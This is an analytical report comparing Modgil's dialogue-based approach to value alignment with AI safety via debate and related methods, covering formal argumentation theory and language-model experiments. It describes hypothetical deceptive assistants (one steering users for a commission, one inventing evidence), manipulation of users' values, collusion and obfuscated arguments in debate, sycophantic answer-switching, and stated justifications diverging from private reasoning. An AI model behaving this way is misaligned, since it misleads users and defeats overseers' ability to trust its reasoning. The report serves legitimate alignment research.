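# Sanjay Modgil's dialogue-based approach to AI alignment compared with AI safety via debate, RLHF and constitutional training

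## What is being compared, and why Modgil proposes dialogue

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's decisions accord with human values and preferences. The worry is that a system which pursues a goal single-mindedly may reach it in ways its operators never intended and would have objected to. Hadfield-Menell (2017), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the task as both working out what another agent prefers and choosing actions that fit those preferences. "What another agent prefers" is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates AI that follows people's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, revealed preferences (the ones their choices display), ideal preferences, interests or values. These can differ within one person. For example, a smoker who buys cigarettes reveals a preference for them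 but may badly want to lose that preference.

Sanjay Modgil, Reader in Artificial Intelligence at King's College London, approaches AI alignment from a background in logic. Modgil studies non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and in particular models such reasoning as a contest between arguments. Modgil's stated long-term aim is to ensure that future machines make decisions aligned with human values. Modgil proposes to do this through dialogue, in which a person and an AI system facing an ethically loaded decision exchange arguments under formal rules. The person's values enter the decision through those arguments, and the AI can learn them for later decisions.

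This report compares Modgil's approach with three better-known methods. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. In constitutional training, an AI does much of the criticism and rating of outputs, based on a written set of principles.

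Modgil's main papers on alignment do not discuss debate, RLHF or constitutional training. The fullest statement of the argument, Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, dates from 2017, a year before the debate proposal. The research roadmap by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, came out when all three methods were well established, but mentions none of them as a route to alignment. Neither does Modgil's essay *Beyond Silos*, which is about regulation. Modgil's *Recent Publications* page also lists a 2018 workshop paper, "Many Kinds of Minds are Better than One: Value Alignment Through Dialogue". Modgil does criticise a related approach, learning values from behaviour, and any verdict on the three methods has to be inferred from that criticism.

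### From value learning to value deliberation

The argument of 2017 has four steps, though Modgil does not number them.

Modgil starts from the claim that nobody can specify human values completely in advance. A designer might try to encode them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, or as logical rules about what is obligatory and forbidden. Modgil points out that either encoding has to hold in changing environments and unprecedented dilemmas. For example, a future AI might be told to maximise human happiness. If happiness depends on brain chemistry and very little on outside circumstances, the AI might lead people into increasingly virtual lives for their own benefit. Rules can also go wrong. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a rescue robot that obeys Asimov's law against letting a human come to harm, and so intervenes when it sees a citizen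 cutting open a victim's throat to perform an emergency tracheostomy.

Few people in the field would dispute this step, but it does not by itself favour dialogue. RLHF relies on much the same idea, since a rater can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. The case for dialogue depends mainly on the next step.

If designers cannot write values down, a machine might learn them by watching people, through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a reward and lets it find the behaviour that earns the most, while the inverse version observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Modgil objects that this assumes that actions reveal values and that people know enough to settle ethical questions. But people often behave badly, and often do not know what to think, especially about new technologies. In the example of British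 fertility law, the government had to decide what to permit in embryo research and could not infer the answer from how people behaved. It appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose deliberations led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

A defender of inverse reinforcement learning could reply that researchers can model people as noisy choosers, who usually but not always pick what they value, and so discount the lapses. This handles weakness of will reasonably well but does little for the embryo case, where people have not yet formed a view for their behaviour to reveal.

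Modgil's later work adds the difficulty of combining preferences across people who disagree, even when a machine has learnt those preferences correctly. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show how the standard method can fail badly. It multiplies each ethical theory's score for an action by the theory's credence (degree of support) and adds up the results. In their example, a firefighting robot can enter a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or a room on the left, where there is an even chance that four people are trapped. Utilitarianism, which counts expected lives, scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. Deontology, which treats saving the person in plain sight as close to an absolute duty, scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Even if utilitarianism has 99% of the credence, the totals are −100.99 for the left room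 and −11.98 for the right, so the robot follows deontology, which has only 1%, and goes right.

The remedy in that paper is statistical, such as ranking the actions by a weighted median, and doesn't involve dialogue. Szabo and Modgil go further. They consider a pipeline that collects people's judgements on simulated dilemmas, infers reward functions from them and aggregates those functions. They argue that simulations strip out context, which affects how far one should trust an ethical theory. For example, a small robot in a burning hospital may be unable to work out reliably whether saving the insulin store will save more lives than saving the patient. Its utilitarian calculation then deserves less weight, however popular utilitarianism is. One alternative they suggest is gathering "thicker" ethical information through structured dialogue. This seems right as far as it goes, because the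 reason behind a preference sometimes shows when the preference stops applying, which the preference alone does not show.

The third step comes from psychology. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people reason poorly alone but well with others, provided that they share an interest in reaching the truth or the right decision. Modgil's final step is to conclude that people and AI systems should work through ethical questions together, which he calls "value deliberation" to distinguish it from value learning. The AI contributes far greater access to information and the ability to look further ahead, while the person contributes the values.

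*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2023) arrives at a similar idea by a different route. It proposes conversations between users and the software agents that help them change their habits, because users can then convey higher-level concepts directly instead of leaving the agent to infer them from behavioural data.

The argument has a gap because Warnock's committee consisted of people. The example supports deliberation over observation, but it would equally support letting people deliberate among themselves and giving the machine the outcome. The third step, together with the machine's store of information, is supposed to justify including the machine in the deliberation.

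### Dialogue and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Modgil's 2017 paper criticises the older method of inverse reinforcement learning. It does not name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016. In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues opened their paper with CIRL, which they call one of the most prominent emerging solutions to value alignment.

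In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the machine interact. According to the University of Cambridge seminar notice *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this interaction allows better teaching strategies to emerge than passive observation. CIRL is a game with two players and one shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that represents what the human values. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over what it might be. Because the robot cannot see the reward it earns, it does better by watching, asking and deferring than by acting on a guess. The human does better by acting in ways that inform the robot about θ. Dragan (2020), in *Pragmatic Pedagogic Value Alignment*, builds a solution on this reciprocity, in which the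 person acts so as to teach and the robot interprets the actions as teaching.

The roadmap's first example shows how dialogue fits naturally into this scheme. A digital assistant offers its user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user picks Miami and, when the assistant asks why, answers that according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. From the choice alone, the assistant could have inferred many other reasons, such as a dislike of long flights. Now that it knows the reason, it can apply it to the next booking, and perhaps to purchases unrelated to travel. Dialogue here is a way of carrying out CIRL, with "why?" serving as a particularly efficient query about θ.

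The second example is harder to fit to CIRL. A user wants abortion made illegal because all humans have a right to life. The machine asks about the death penalty, which the user supports, and the user then narrows the principle to exempt those who have taken a life. The conversation has changed the user's principle rather than uncovered one they already held. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want this, and they list helping people to refine their ethical positions among the benefits. In the CIRL game, however, θ is fixed and known to the human. Dialogue of this sort therefore corrects CIRL as well as implementing it, and it brings back the 2017 complaint that people are often unsure what they value. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do not mention this departure from CIRL in the roadmap.

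It matters because a machine that can change θ can match it either by learning the person's values or by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, that AI systems increasingly influence such change, and that an approach to alignment has to prevent the illegitimate kind without blocking the legitimate. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues partly answer this by stipulating that the AI's role is to explore the space of ethical reasoning, not to win the user over to a particular judgement. But they do not include this stipulation in their formal requirements or explain how to check that a machine is keeping to it.

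### Does reasoning together work with a machine?

Mercier and Sperber's theory, as Modgil summarises it, is that reasoning evolved for communication. The usual view is that reasoning exists to help an individual reach true beliefs, which makes confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks, a defect. On their theory, the bias is useful to speakers, who produce reasons for their own side because they need listeners to believe them. Listeners demand those reasons and look for counter-arguments to avoid being misled. The bias goes unchecked when someone reasons alone, but in a group each member argues one side and the others check the arguments.

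The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, reports the usual figures: about 90% of individuals fail the abstract version, but small groups succeed 70 to 80% of the time if at least one member has seen the answer. The improvement seems to come more from exchanging arguments than from simply being in a group.

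The result is striking, but two features limit how widely it applies. First, the puzzle has a correct answer that anyone can verify once somebody explains it, so a single member with the right idea can convince the group. Ethical questions rarely have answers like that. Second, the members are roughly equals, so each can follow and test what the others say, which makes the checking effective.

A person arguing with a far better-informed machine is in a different position. The roadmap's abortion dialogue ends with the machine supplying links to studies on whether giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. Few users could judge whether the selection was fair. The machine may also be a poor critic because it defers too easily. Pecher cites research in which language models abandon correct positions to agree with the majority, because their training rewards agreeableness.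 Modgil treats the inequality as an advantage, since the machine contributes facts and the person contributes values. He may be right, but Mercier and Sperber's evidence concerns the benefits of mutual criticism, not those of pooling what two parties know.

In May 2026, Pecher tested whether argument helps non-human reasoners, in a master's dissertation at the University of Bath. Four language models, ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to tempt models into repeating popular misconceptions. Each model then criticised all the others' answers and revised its own, for four rounds and without a judge. Pecher ran the whole exercise three times.

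The models' scores rose overall and drew closer together. Pecher then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones caused the improvement. When irrelevant text replaced the criticism, the weaker models got worse. When each model revised alone, scores hardly changed. Groups of four identical models did not improve at any of the three sizes tried, and the small and medium ones got slightly worse. Disagreement between different models therefore seems to matter, but it is not enough, because a mixed group of very small models also declined. We would expect this from the Wason results, since someone in the group has to have the right answer.

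A closer look at ten of the questions gives suggestive but shaky evidence that criticism helped. The models' answers were right about nine times in ten after valid criticism and only about half the time after invalid criticism, but easy questions would tend to produce both sound criticism and correct answers, even if neither influenced the other. Pecher also counts 18 more correct answers with argument than with solo revision, but the published breakdown adds up to 16, and two of those arose before any criticism. In the same breakdown, the three smaller models gained from argument, while the largest gave seven fewer correct answers than it did alone. Wrong majorities also led models that had started out right to change to wrong answers, and on a few occasions one model gradually persuaded the whole group that another participant was a copy of itself, although the transcript showed otherwise.

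Pecher ran no significance tests and describes the findings as suggestive. They give some support to the idea that argument between differing reasoners can correct errors even when no human psychology is involved. Modgil had less evidence for this in 2017. However, no people took part, and TruthfulQA has an answer key. If the pattern held for a person and a machine, the weaker party would gain most. On questions of fact that would usually be the person, but questions of value have no answer key for identifying the weaker party.

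## When a claim counts as established in Modgil's dialogues

In one of Modgil's dialogues, a claim counts as established if an argument for it survives the counter-arguments the participants have raised. The exact meaning of "survives" comes from a theory of argument that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

### Arguments, attacks and defeats

Dung's theory represents a dispute as an argument framework, made up of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which. The outcome depends only on this pattern of defeats, whatever the arguments are about.

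One argument attacks another when they conflict, for example when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. In Modgil's version, an attack by X on Y becomes a defeat unless Y ranks strictly above X, written X ≺ Y. The ranking might reflect how reliable the sources are, which of two laws is more recent, or how someone orders the values at stake.

A set of arguments defends an argument X if, for every argument that defeats X, some member of the set defeats that argument. The grounded extension is the most cautious set of justified arguments. Its construction starts with the arguments that nothing defeats, adds every argument that these defend, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. In symbols, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the grounded extension of a finite framework is the set at which the sequence ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), … stops growing. If two arguments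 defeat each other and no other argument defends either one, both stay out. Less cautious rules would allow a reasoner to pick either one.

In the holiday dialogue from the 2024 roadmap, let A be the argument for Dubai, B the argument for Miami, and C the argument that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. A and B attack each other, because the user can take only one of the holidays, and C attacks A. If the user has ranked nothing, all these attacks are defeats. Nothing defeats C, so C is in the grounded extension. B is in it too, because C defeats A, the only argument that defeats B. The grounded extension is therefore {B, C}, and Miami wins. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues reach the same result, although they write at one point that C defeats the argument for Miami, which would make Dubai the winner.

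The user's rankings can change this:

| Ranking | Remaining defeats | Grounded extension | Holiday established |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B defeat each other; C defeats A | {B, C} | Miami |
| A above C | A and B defeat each other | {C} | Neither |
| A above both B and C | A defeats B | {A, C} | Dubai |

C is undefeated in every row, so a user who chooses Dubai has accepted the report about labour practices but given it less weight than the holiday.

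The result depends heavily on the choice to have C attack A but not the reverse. One could argue that A also attacks C, since going to Dubai and staying away on principle are incompatible. Then every argument would have a defeater, and the grounded extension would be empty until the user ranked something. So whoever turns the conversation into a framework can affect the result before the evaluation begins.

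This is partly why Modgil and Henry Prakken developed ASPIC+, a set of guidelines for building arguments and identifying the attacks between them. ASPIC+ arguments chain premises together using strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which usually hold. "If a resort suits the user's budget and tastes, book it" is a defeasible rule. An opponent could dispute a premise (the price has gone up), dispute the conclusion (another booking would be better), or deny that the rule applies here (the resort is closed that week). This last attack, called an undercut, succeeds whatever the preferences are. Modgil and Prakken also designed the guidelines to keep the results rational. For example, the conclusions of the arguments in an extension should never contradict one another. Dung's theory cannot ensure this by itself because it doesn't represent the content of the arguments.

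### From one reasoner to a dialogue

The framework described so far could apply to a single reasoner with a fixed set of beliefs. In a dialogue, that set grows as people speak. Each participant builds arguments from private beliefs and from what the others have said, and adds claims and arguments to a shared public record, Δ. Participants can also ask questions, concede points and retract earlier statements.

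Every move after the first replies to one earlier move, so the moves form a tree with the opening claim at its root. A counter-argument counts as an attack on the move it replies to. So does "why?", because it puts the burden of proof on whoever made the claim. An argument that answers "why?" counts as an attack on the question, but a concession is not an attack.

A move is winning if all the attacking replies to it are losing, and otherwise it is losing. A move at the end of a branch has no replies, so it is winning. Working back up the tree from these moves determines whether the opening claim is winning.

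Suppose the user proposes Miami, the assistant counters with Dubai, and the user replies that Dubai has unethical labour practices. Nobody has answered this reply, so it is winning, which makes the proposal of Dubai losing and the proposal of Miami winning. The assistant then asks why it should believe the claim about labour practices. This question is unanswered and therefore winning, so the claim is now losing, the proposal of Dubai is winning and the proposal of Miami is losing. When the user answers by citing Amnesty International, each of these moves changes status again, and the proposal of Miami is back to winning.

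Modgil reports a result that connects the tree to the framework. For any claim α:

some move claiming α is winning ⇔ Δ |~ α

The right-hand side means that α follows from the public record by non-monotonic reasoning, which is to say that α is the conclusion of a justified argument in the framework built from Δ. The result establishes both soundness (left to right), meaning that a claim wins only if it follows from what the participants have asserted, and completeness (right to left), meaning that every claim that follows will win once somebody has made it. Other proofs show that argument frameworks yield the same conclusions as several established non-monotonic logics. For those logics, a group that follows the dialogue rules reaches the conclusions that a single logician would draw from everything the group had said.

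The result assumes that the participants play "logically perfectly", Modgil's term for making every argument that they could build from Δ and that the rules allow. Suppose the user mentions early on that they boycott countries with bad labour records, and later cites Amnesty on Dubai, but nobody combines the two into an argument. Dubai might then win in the tree even though it loses in the framework built from Δ. Real participants will often miss arguments like this. In classical logic even a few premises generate infinitely many arguments, so nobody could make them all. Modgil has worked with Marcello D'Agostino on versions of the theory for reasoners with limited resources.

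Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which Δ contains everything the participants believe, whether or not they have said it. They assume that the participants are honest and exhaustive, which they consider reasonable because the participants are cooperating. That might be a fair assumption about two doctors discussing a patient, but it is harder to justify in AI alignment, where whether the machine is honest and cooperative is a large part of what we want to find out.

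### Arguing about preferences

In the holiday example, the user's ranking of A and C came from outside the framework. In practice, people argue about rankings too, especially those that involve values. In the 2017 workshop paper *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, Modgil brings these disputes inside the framework by letting arguments attack attacks. If X is an argument for the ranking Y ≺ Z, then X attacks Y's attack on Z.

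In Modgil's example, one speaker says that London will be dry because CNN forecast sunshine, and the other says that it will be wet because the BBC forecast rain. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker adds that CNN is statistically more accurate, which cancels the BBC argument's attack on the CNN argument. The second speaker replies that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the attack in the opposite direction. The accuracy and trustworthiness arguments now conflict. The first speaker finally argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instincts about trustworthiness. This cancels the trustworthiness argument's attack on the accuracy argument, so the claim that London will be dry wins.

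Similarly, a user who says that price matters more to them than labour conditions gives an argument for ranking A above C. That argument removes C's attack on A for as long as no other argument defeats it.

The roadmap's abortion dialogue shows how strict this can be. When the user says that the right to life takes precedence over a woman's right to choose, the user's proposal to ban abortion becomes established. The machine then asks why, and that question alone removes the established status until the user gives a reason for the ranking. Many people would struggle to give a further reason for their most basic values. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues accept that a conflict between rights may be impossible to settle, and suggest that the dialogue could then turn to the consequences of a ban. But people can rank consequences differently too, so the dialogue may end with neither side's view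 established.

In Dung's original theory, enlarging a set of arguments never reduces what it defends, so the step-by-step construction always leads to a unique smallest solution. This can fail in the extended theory, where arguments can attack attacks. Modgil notes that the guarantee still holds for "hierarchical" frameworks, in which arguments about preferences sit in layers above the arguments they rank.

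When someone answers "why?", they add a step to their original argument. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, the longer version may be weaker, and may no longer defeat an argument that the original defeated. Earlier dialogue systems had to assume this would not happen. Letting participants argue about rankings as they go also has the unexpected benefit of removing the need for that assumption, because they can rank the longer argument afresh.

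There is not yet a proof that the tree and the framework still agree. In 2017 Modgil proposed restrictions on the moves and conjectured that they would make a claim win in the tree exactly when it is justified in the extended framework. In 2024 Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed this among the results to be shown. So the guarantee has been proven only for disputes in which the rankings are fixed in advance, and not yet for disputes about the rankings themselves, which matter most for deciding ethical questions through dialogue.

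### Schemes, critical questions and unstated premises

Few people talk in premises and inference rules, so Modgil's main tool for connecting ordinary talk to formal argument is the argument scheme, a template for a common kind of argument that comes with critical questions for challenging it. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued more than 60 schemes. The most important one here is the argument for action, which has the form "in circumstances S, doing A will achieve goal G and so promote value V." It has sixteen critical questions, such as whether S is true and whether doing A would demote some other value.

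Both holiday proposals fit this scheme, with "going on holiday" as the goal and "pleasure" as the value. The user's objection to Dubai answers the question of whether the action demotes other values. Because the objection relies on Amnesty, it is an argument from expert opinion, and the assistant could challenge it with the critical questions for that scheme. A person or machine that knows the scheme therefore has a list of possible replies.

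But the standard schemes are often too general. Modgil describes a system that helped clinicians argue about whether to give a donated organ to a particular patient. They needed schemes written specifically for medical safety. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect ethics to need its own schemes, such as one for arguments that appeal to rights. They have begun to draw up a taxonomy from Kialo, a website that hosts structured debates.

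People also use enthymemes, which are arguments with a premise or conclusion left unstated. In one of Modgil's examples, Paul argues that Tony Blair is no longer a public figure and that information about his affair is not in the public interest, so nobody should publish it. Trevor replies, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". Trevor clearly disagrees, but he could be attacking the claim that Blair has left public life, the claim that the affair is a private matter, or the inference to the conclusion. Modgil proposes that the system prompt Paul to ask Trevor which he means. Andreas Xydis, Modgil and others later developed sound and complete dialogues that handle enthymemes, but only with the standard version of ASPIC+, in which nobody can argue about preferences.

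### Tests on language models

A language model could take part in these dialogues only if it could recognise how people are arguing. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tested seven models on sorting arguments by scheme: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. These models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

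The main test used 686 arguments people had written on Kialo, covering seven schemes. The researchers varied the instructions, sometimes adding worked examples, definitions of the schemes or a request to reason step by step. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.65. It scored 0.62 on the enthymemes, so unstated conclusions made little difference. An older and much smaller language model that researchers had trained on the task had already reached 0.63.

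The models did far better on arguments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On four schemes that appear in both collections, the best score was 1.00 for the machine-written arguments and 0.72 for the human ones. Much of this gap probably comes from the wording, since the machine-written arguments label their premises and often repeat phrases from the scheme's definition, such as "is an expert in". Real users do not talk like this, so 0.72 is the more relevant figure. But human annotators agreed only moderately on the right labels for the Kialo arguments, so some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable readings.

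Once the schemes are recognised, someone still has to work out which arguments win. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compares models' judgments with those of a formal method called QuAD. QuAD gives each argument a degree of acceptability, whereas the grounded extension only includes or excludes it. Supporting arguments raise this number and attacking arguments lower it, with stronger arguments having more effect. The models had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest, using a numbered list that didn't show which attacked or supported which.

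The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, on 19 short online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. With plain instructions, the models' average correlation with QuAD's ranking of the arguments in the online debates was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. The same method reached 0.35 on the play, with lower correlations on the two long acts than on the short one. Shuffling the arguments while keeping the same attacks and supports does not change QuAD's rankings, but it lowered Llama 3's correlation from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

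These results are less damaging for Modgil's approach than they look, because ordinary software can compute the grounded extension once the attacks are known. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues envisage a separate protocol manager to support the evaluation. A language model would mainly need to identify the arguments and the relations between them. Sanayei and colleagues also tested this, and found that models given worked examples recovered the attacks and supports with an average F1 of 0.71 on the online debates and just under 0.6 on the play. The models did better at this task, but a single missing attack can reverse an outcome, as the holiday example shows. Newer models may well do much better on both tasks.

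More recently, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert's *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested whether models can defend their own arguments. The study gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. For each answer, a judge model identified the scheme and adapted its critical questions to the dilemma, and the original model then had to answer them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the original model's claims were reasonable to believe, bore on the conclusion and gave enough support for it.

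The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mistral Large 2512 and Llama 3.3. Most of these are much newer than the models in the 2025 studies, although the leading companies have since released stronger ones. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 out of 1, so the models could generally engage with objections to their reasoning. But the proportion of defences that failed at least one criterion ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failures mostly involved too little support for the conclusion, and tended to occur alongside hedging under questioning. Outright self-contradiction was rare, at about 2% of defences.

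The scoring penalizes hedging more than Modgil would. A model may lose marks for narrowing its claim after a good objection, although narrowing a claim can be progress in an inquiry dialogue. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning a model wrote before answering with the justification it gave the user. They left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. Each of the other eight models used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and Llama 3.3 did so in 42%. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A user who saw only the justifications would therefore overestimate how much the models' reasoning relied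 on consequences.

Some of the mismatch may be noise, since a single model labelled all the schemes and reliable labelling is hard. But random errors would not easily explain the shift towards consequences. More seriously, the private reasoning may not show what drove the answer either. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the companies' summaries of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

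The main limit of Modgil's guarantee is that it covers only what the participants say. If the assistant invents a report of labour abuses in Miami and the user does not question it, an argument that relies on it can be justified in the same sense as one that relies on a real report. The assistant can also use only true premises without revealing its real reason. For example, an assistant that steers users towards Miami because the resort pays a commission could cite the genuine Amnesty report, answer every critical question correctly and win the dialogue.

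## Adversarial exchange and the human judge

The assistant that earns a commission on Miami bookings would find it harder to hide its motive if a second assistant gained by exposing it. This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided.

### The debate game

Two debaters, typically copies of one model, each state an answer to the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater only for winning. Because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without debating them.

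Irving and colleagues also use a holiday as their example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out most of what one could say about either place, but this doesn't matter if both debaters are strong, because either would have used a better objection if there were one.

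The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to be honest. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for human judges, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

In the analogy, a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. It can decide problems in NP if one powerful AI supplies a solution for it to check. If two debaters play optimally for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory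 and no limit on time.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, which the judge has no time to count. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

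The 2018 experiment was much simpler and used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

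These results come from games in which the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and they could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore shows that opponents can select more informative evidence than random selection does, but it barely tests whether people can recognize a false argument.

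### Persuasion, inquiry and honesty

Debate is a persuasion dialogue, in which each side tries to win someone over to its claim. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want people and AI systems to hold inquiry dialogues, in which the participants look for the right answer together. They call zero-sum persuasion "clearly unsuitable" for this. In an inquiry, two participants can combine what they know into one argument, and either can attack their own arguments. In a debate about where to go on vacation, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, even if Hawaii is the best choice. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural among people who are learning from each other.

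A supporter of debate would object to the roadmap's assumption that the participants are honest, because training is supposed to produce that honesty. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, which would make the game more cooperative, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against, so the two could collude on a consistent set of lies. In a zero-sum game, each debater has a reason to expose the other's lies.

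This objection seems decisive if the dialogue is meant to make a machine honest or to test whether it is. It is weaker if people already have good grounds to trust the machine and are using dialogue to work out what they value. Modgil's proposal fits the second situation better, but the roadmap does not explain how people would come to have those grounds for trust.

The two methods are also more alike than the labels suggest. Modgil's dialogues generalise a game in which a proponent defends an argument and has to answer every attack an opponent makes. In the complexity result, likewise, Alice wins if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q:

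∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Both results assume ideal play. Modgil's participants must make every relevant argument they can, while the debaters need only find the best one at each turn, so a debate can follow a single branch of the tree.

The main difference is that an unanswered move at the end of a branch wins automatically in Modgil's tree, while in a debate a person decides who was more convincing. Modgil's guarantee is therefore relative to what the participants have asserted. Under the debate guarantee, which is relative to the judge's checks, optimal play leads to the verdict the judge would reach if somebody could work through every possible line of argument. An opponent has an incentive to challenge an invented report about labour abuses, but the challenge helps only if the judge can tell who is right.

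If the earlier choice between Dubai and Miami were put to a debate, each debater would propose one resort. The Miami debater would cite the Amnesty report, and the Dubai debater might reply that it does not cover this resort's staff. The user would then pick a winner without having to give a reason. The system would learn which side had won but would have to guess whether labour practices or something else had decided the user's choice.

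Debate also allows for questions that have no clear answer. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward her if she could defend that position. This outcome resembles a grounded extension that contains neither holiday.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

The 2018 result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

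Beth Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem in experiments at OpenAI, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours in 2026. People debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. A debater could win by giving a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither debater could find. If the honest debater said that there must be a mistake somewhere, the other could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Modgil's dialogues have the same problem, because an argument that nobody can defeat counts as justified.

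Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, ensures that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this by changing who has to find the error. A prover breaks the main claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument contains an error that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to the subclaims, and the prover cannot show which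 one is wrong. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

But an estimator could also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

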